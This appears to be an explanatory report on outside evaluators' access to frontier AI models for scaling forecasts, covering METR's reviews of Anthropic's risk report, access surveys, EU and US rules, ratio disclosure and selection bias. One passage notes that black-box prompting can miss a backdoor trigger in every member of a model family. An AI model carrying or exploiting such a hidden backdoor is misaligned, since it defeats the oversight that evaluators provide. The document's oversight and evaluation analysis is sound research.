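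By August, Anthropic was less sure of its position. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main systems, and that the company's most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

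METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is technically correct for that figure, but a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

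The number of redactions is a poor guide to how thorough an assessment was. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of the August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers used only the company's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

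### One company and a small team

Internal data let METR reject an explanation based on training compute, which it could not have done by analyzing release dates. The remaining causes are harder to separate with data from one company, because Anthropic was hiring and using more AI at the same time between 2025 and 2026. A second company that made only one of these changes, or made them at different times, would provide a useful comparison. The pilot with four companies could have led to such a study, but METR did not publish the necessary comparisons.

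The small team is another limitation, because few people saw the evidence and even they disagreed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. Readers can't inspect the evidence, so they have to put more trust in the people who did, although neither the job offer nor the concern about access shows that the estimate is biased.

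In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing companies is premature because researchers have not settled how to measure the risks. An accountant can check a company's books privately because everyone knows the rules. Researchers have no comparable rules for deciding how much AI speeds up research, and such rules are hard to develop if the best evidence stays private.

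Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a first set of figures, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Forecasters could use such figures to test whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, especially if other companies reported the same measures.

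## What access each analysis needs and what evaluators get

METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration because Anthropic let it see the compute figures. External evaluators typically get only one finished model, an interface for prompting it, and a week or a few weeks before release, which is too little to forecast how performance changes with scale.

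Existing access schemes and laws mostly concern how closely an evaluator may examine a single model, and they don't guarantee independent evaluators access to a model family or its compute figures. Developers could supply many of these figures as ratios, which reveal far less than absolute numbers.

### The 2023 survey

Bucknall and Trager studied 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to April 2023 and recorded what kind of model access each one used. In 32 papers, the researchers used their own organisation's models. Another 22 used open models, six used a company's API and six used a mixture. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used internal models, compared with one of the 18 from academics.

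Model families were especially common in papers that evaluated models. That work usually required little more than the ability to prompt a model family. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five AI organisations, then added papers that cited those publications.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, because published papers can't show what researchers gave up. Seven, all academics, said access strongly influenced which projects they took on. One said there were "entire projects" their group might have done with better access. Another could not study how fine-tuning changes behaviour because they had no practical way to fine-tune a large model. The interviews show that limited access affected real projects, but the sample is too small to show how much research the field has lost.

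Eight of the 12 interviewees complained about missing information. They often didn't know which version of a model they were using, or whether its developer had trained it on human feedback. In a case outside the interviews, a writer publicly attributed a model's odd behaviour to such training, then learned from several sources that the model had never had it. A forecaster who is wrong about how a model was trained could mistake the effect of post-training for an effect of model size.

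Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build research APIs. The APIs would offer log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens), fine-tuning, information about each model's size and training, and model families whose members differ in only one respect. They would also keep old models available, because evaluators studying trends cannot run new tests on withdrawn models.

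### Access since 2023

Some evaluators now get more access. In early 2026 METR read the raw reasoning of internal models at four companies, and later that year its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Researchers without such arrangements can use open ladders such as Delphi, which did not exist when the survey was done.

But this progress is uneven. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A mid-2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, warns of a growing gap between the models company staff use and those outsiders can get. According to the post, the strongest internal models were not for sale in late June.

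Forum comments under the post give some examples, though they are weak evidence of general practice. One commenter recalled that outsiders could once get GPT-4's base model just by asking. Another pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, reportedly had no such version of Anthropic's Claude Fable, whose safeguards restricted work on AI research.

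Safeguards can distort a trend if they apply only to the newest model. Suppose that, without safeguards, three successive models would score 20%, 30% and 40% on a test, but a filter blocks a quarter of the newest model's correct answers. Its score falls to 30%, matching the previous model's, and progress appears to have stopped.

### The least each analysis needs

The table gives rough minimum requirements for the main kinds of analysis.

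| Analysis | Models | Measurements | Information about the models | Time and inference budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss law | At least five, trained to one recipe | Log-probabilities on known text, or the developer's own losses | N and D, and whether each run finished its learning-rate schedule | Low, since each model reads the text once |
| Task-score law | The same, with some scoring above guessing | Answers, plus log-probabilities for the two-step method | N and D, or C if D/N is fixed | Hundreds of questions per model, at equal token limits |
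| Pooled comparison | About a dozen, from several families | Answers to the new test | Scores on standard benchmarks, C, and any training on similar tasks | Low if benchmark scores already exist |
| Behaviour trend | Several sizes with the same post-training | Answers to artificial and realistic versions of a test | N or C, and details of post-training | Two full tests per model |
| Time trend | Successive releases | Results on long tasks | Release dates | Weeks, with up to tens of millions of tokens per attempt |
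| Attribution of progress | None, if the evaluator trusts the developer's scores | Internal scores, including those of unreleased models | Dates, C for each run, compute for experiments, staff numbers and gains from better methods | About eleven weeks in METR's case |

An evaluator who wants to separate the effects of N and D in the loss law also needs some models with unusual ratios of training text to model size. Studying reinforcement learning requires checkpoints from that stage and the amount of compute used to produce each one.

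Only the time trend works with the access evaluators normally get, which helps explain why it dominates public forecasting. An evaluator could add a pooled comparison using public scores and published compute estimates. The analyses in the other rows all require something that companies seldom give outsiders.

Much of the debate about access has instead concerned depth. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an evaluator send prompts and read answers but not look inside the model, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, their choice of prompts can bias the results, and they can easily mistake the cause of the behavior they see. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger phrase is unlikely to find it by sending prompts, so black-box tests of a whole family could miss a backdoor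 in every member.

An evaluator who can inspect every parameter of one model can count them but still has only one point on the scaling curve, so deeper access doesn't replace access to a model family.

### Ratios instead of absolute figures

Many forecasts need only the ratio of compute between models. A developer may be willing to say that one model took four times as much compute as another, even if it is unwilling to say how much it used.

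Suppose that loss follows L = E + A × C^(−b). The developer keeps the compute of its smallest model, C₀, secret and reveals only that each model used k times as much. Substituting C = k × C₀ gives:

L = E + A′ × k^(−b), where A′ = A × C₀^(−b)

The constant A′ absorbs the secret number, so the evaluator can still estimate E and b and forecast the loss of a model trained with any multiple of the original compute.

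Microsoft's formula for its small models shows how this works. It gives losses of 1.124, 1.031 and 0.958 for relative compute of 1, 4 and 16. The first fourfold increase lowers the loss by 0.093 and the second by 0.073, or 0.78 times as much. If the pattern continues, the next increase will lower it by 0.057, to 0.901. Microsoft's full formula gives the same answer, but the evaluator has not needed to know that the first model used 10^22 FLOP. (Real losses contain noise, so an actual forecast would need more than three models.)

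The same method works for task scores, and for N and D separately if the developer gives a ratio for each. Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that the relative sizes of a family's members might be enough to study scaling laws.

Ratios could also help outsiders check METR's conclusion about Anthropic. If Anthropic published how much its training compute grew each year, without the totals, readers could see whether growth had sped up. They would need similar figures for the compute used in experiments to test the argument that research compute explains part of the acceleration.

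Evaluators need absolute compute figures, not just ratios within each family, to tell which of two companies gets more from the same compute, or whether a model has passed a legal threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Rounding the ratios makes the slope less precise. If "four times" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5, a 10-point gain implies a slope of between 15 and 18 points per tenfold increase in compute. Ratios keep the absolute figures secret only until the developer publishes one of them, because anyone with the ratios can then work out the rest.

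### Three access levels without a family

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for external evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes what the previous one offers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, and versions without safety training | Training topics, system prompt, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
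| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and control over sampling | Detailed test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients and custom training | Detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

None of the levels includes model families, parameter counts or training compute. AL3 includes the proportions of different kinds of training data but not the total number of tokens. The paper mentions model size mainly as a secret that log-probabilities might help an evaluator uncover.

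A company could therefore grant the highest level of access and still leave evaluators unable to make a scaling forecast. An evaluator with AL2 could measure the loss of each checkpoint but might not know how much text the model had been trained on by then, and would have no smaller models for comparison. The omission is understandable because the levels are meant for testing a particular model. But if regulators adopt them as the definition of good access, companies will have little reason to offer what forecasters need.

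*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) builds on the same three levels. It places "training metadata" at the second level. This term could cover token counts and compute, but the paper doesn't specify either.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends sharing relevant information about training and earlier test results. An evaluator could cite the standard when asking for compute figures, but its wording suits tests of a single system better than comparisons across a model family.

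### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code contains most of the provisions that matter for forecasting.

Before release, a company that has signed the Code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. It must give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. The company is exempt if it searches properly and can't find a suitable evaluator, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

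The second exemption will often apply to a smaller model in the same family with lower scores. External evaluators may therefore get access to only the most capable member of a family. After release, the Code also requires free access for some independent evaluators, but again to the most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards.

**Evaluation during training.** The Code requires companies to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at suitable trigger points, which they may define by training compute. The results could form a useful curve, but companies don't have to involve outsiders in the tests.

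For each major risk, companies must give "estimates of timelines" for when they expect a model to exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that took this seriously would record its forecasts and check them against the results.

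The EU's AI Office receives the timelines without redactions, but the public may see only a summary. The Code also lists "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities" among the things a company might report to the Office. That covers a surprising discovery about scaling, but not necessarily the ordinary scaling curve a forecaster wants.

The AI Office can get much more than independent evaluators can. The Act requires developers to document their models' parameter counts and training compute. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* explains that companies give the Office this kind of information only when it asks. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to a model "including source code".

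The Office could use these powers to build a scaling curve for a company's commercial models. Information about the small models in a ladder is harder to get, because the duty to document applies to models on the market and most of the small ones never go on sale. Staffing could also be a problem. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

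American state laws focus more on publication. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model or see its training compute.

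### Testing at intervals of compute

Some companies once promised to test their models each time compute grew by a fixed factor. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a factor of four and also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a factor of six.

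The chosen factor determines how far a capability can rise between tests. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of dangerous capabilities, the company's threshold is 50%, and the logit of the score rises by 1.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, about the same slope as in the earlier threshold example.

| Compute growth between tests | Score at the next test |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 48% |
| 4 times | 56% |
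| 6 times | 61% |

Only the shortest interval gives the company another test before the model passes the threshold. With either longer interval, the company would have to use earlier results to forecast when the model will pass the threshold, or set its alarm well below 50%.

Later policies rely less on fixed multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of post-training improvements. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 versions no longer specify a compute multiple. Fixed multiples have become harder to apply as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, where the same increase can have very different effects. But without them, companies have more freedom to decide when to test and may produce fewer evenly spaced results for fitting a curve.

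METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, includes a promise to "develop scaling laws to forecast how much training compute" would take a model past the company's thresholds. A company that adopted this clause could schedule its tests around the forecast. An outsider would still need the underlying scores and compute ratios to check the forecast.

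### The developers' case

A scaling curve is more commercially sensitive than a single test score. It shows how much a company gains from additional compute, and rivals could use it to find out whether their own methods are worse. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that even knowing a model's size can encourage others to build one as large. If the model has dangerous abilities, this is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in the METR assessment.

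Access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can use log-probabilities to learn details of a model's architecture. With full access to a model's internal activity, an attacker might be able to approximately reconstruct its parameters. Evaluators could leak secrets by accident, have their passwords stolen, or carry knowledge from one company to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, held workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists and identified seven categories of risk, including model theft and accidental exposure.

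The developer's staff have to prepare the models, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. Some of this work must be repeated for each model in a family. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, supports external assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) and describes them as a complement to internal testing.

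These concerns are serious, but they apply more to some parts of scaling analysis than others. Small models are less attractive to thieves than a company's best model, and the evaluator often needs only answers, losses and ratios, not parameters or internal activity. That leaves the scaling curve as the main thing to protect.

### Ways to protect the information

Evaluators can work on a company's premises, where the company can more easily control what they take away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" in a section heading. METR's work at Anthropic the following year showed that on-site work is feasible, at least for examining data and interviewing staff. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models, so the visit is not evidence that companies will let outsiders run experiments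 on a whole ladder of models.

Parts of a research API also exist. Charnock and colleagues report that companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with confidential details of how the filters work. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

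Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer in which an evaluator's code can run on a developer's data without either side seeing the other's secrets. They are still inconvenient because everyone involved has to be online at once, and they are too inefficient for routine work on very large models. Scaling analysis needs much less data and computation. A table of sizes, token counts and losses for twenty models is tiny, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's program finds each end of the forecast range for a simple scaling law in under a minute. The enclave could return only that range and keep the table secret.

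However, an enclave can't verify that the developer entered the right numbers. The evaluator could check some of them by measuring the loss of a few models through an API. Checking training compute is harder and might require inspecting the training logs.

Redaction is the simplest option, and METR has used it with several companies. It works better if readers know what kind of information is missing and why. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as they safely can. For a scaling curve, a company could remove the absolute compute figures and leave the ratios, so readers could still repeat the forecast.

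### Who chooses the models

If the developer chooses which models to show, an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion even with excellent access to each one. Developers often have several versions of a model at each size, which differ in random seed or post-training. The scores in this invented example are from a test of a dangerous skill.

| Training compute | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
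| 10^22 FLOP | 4% | 6% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 12% | 12% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 24% | 32% |

If the company shows the models that scored 6%, 12% and 24%, a straight line fitted to the logits gives a forecast of 41% at 10^25 FLOP. If it shows those that scored 4%, 12% and 32%, the forecast is 61%. All of the scores are genuine, but only the second forecast exceeds a threshold of 50%. The company could produce the lower forecast without intending to mislead anyone, by choosing the small models that work best and a cautious version of the large one.

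Companies usually choose the evaluator as well. The EU Code requires them to explain that choice to the AI Office and to let evaluators control the publication of their findings. For evaluations after release, companies can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections help evaluators report bad news about the models they tested, but don't help them find out which models they weren't shown.

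Evaluators may also be reluctant to discuss their access. In the replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a METR researcher wrote that METR's disclosures would depend on its agreement with the company, but that it would usually report access problems when it published its evaluation. Another contributor argued that evaluators should keep special access quiet so that companies don't get requests from everyone else. Others objected that this would prevent evaluators from complaining publicly about poor access. Secrecy would also keep readers from judging whether safeguards had lowered a model's score.

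A developer could reduce selection bias by listing every training run above a certain size, including failed and unreleased ones, before the evaluator tests anything. The evaluator would then choose which models to examine, at random if there were too many to test. The evaluator could also use the smaller models to forecast the largest model's score, and publish the forecast before testing that model. If the developer had shown an unrepresentative set of small models, the forecast might be visibly wrong.
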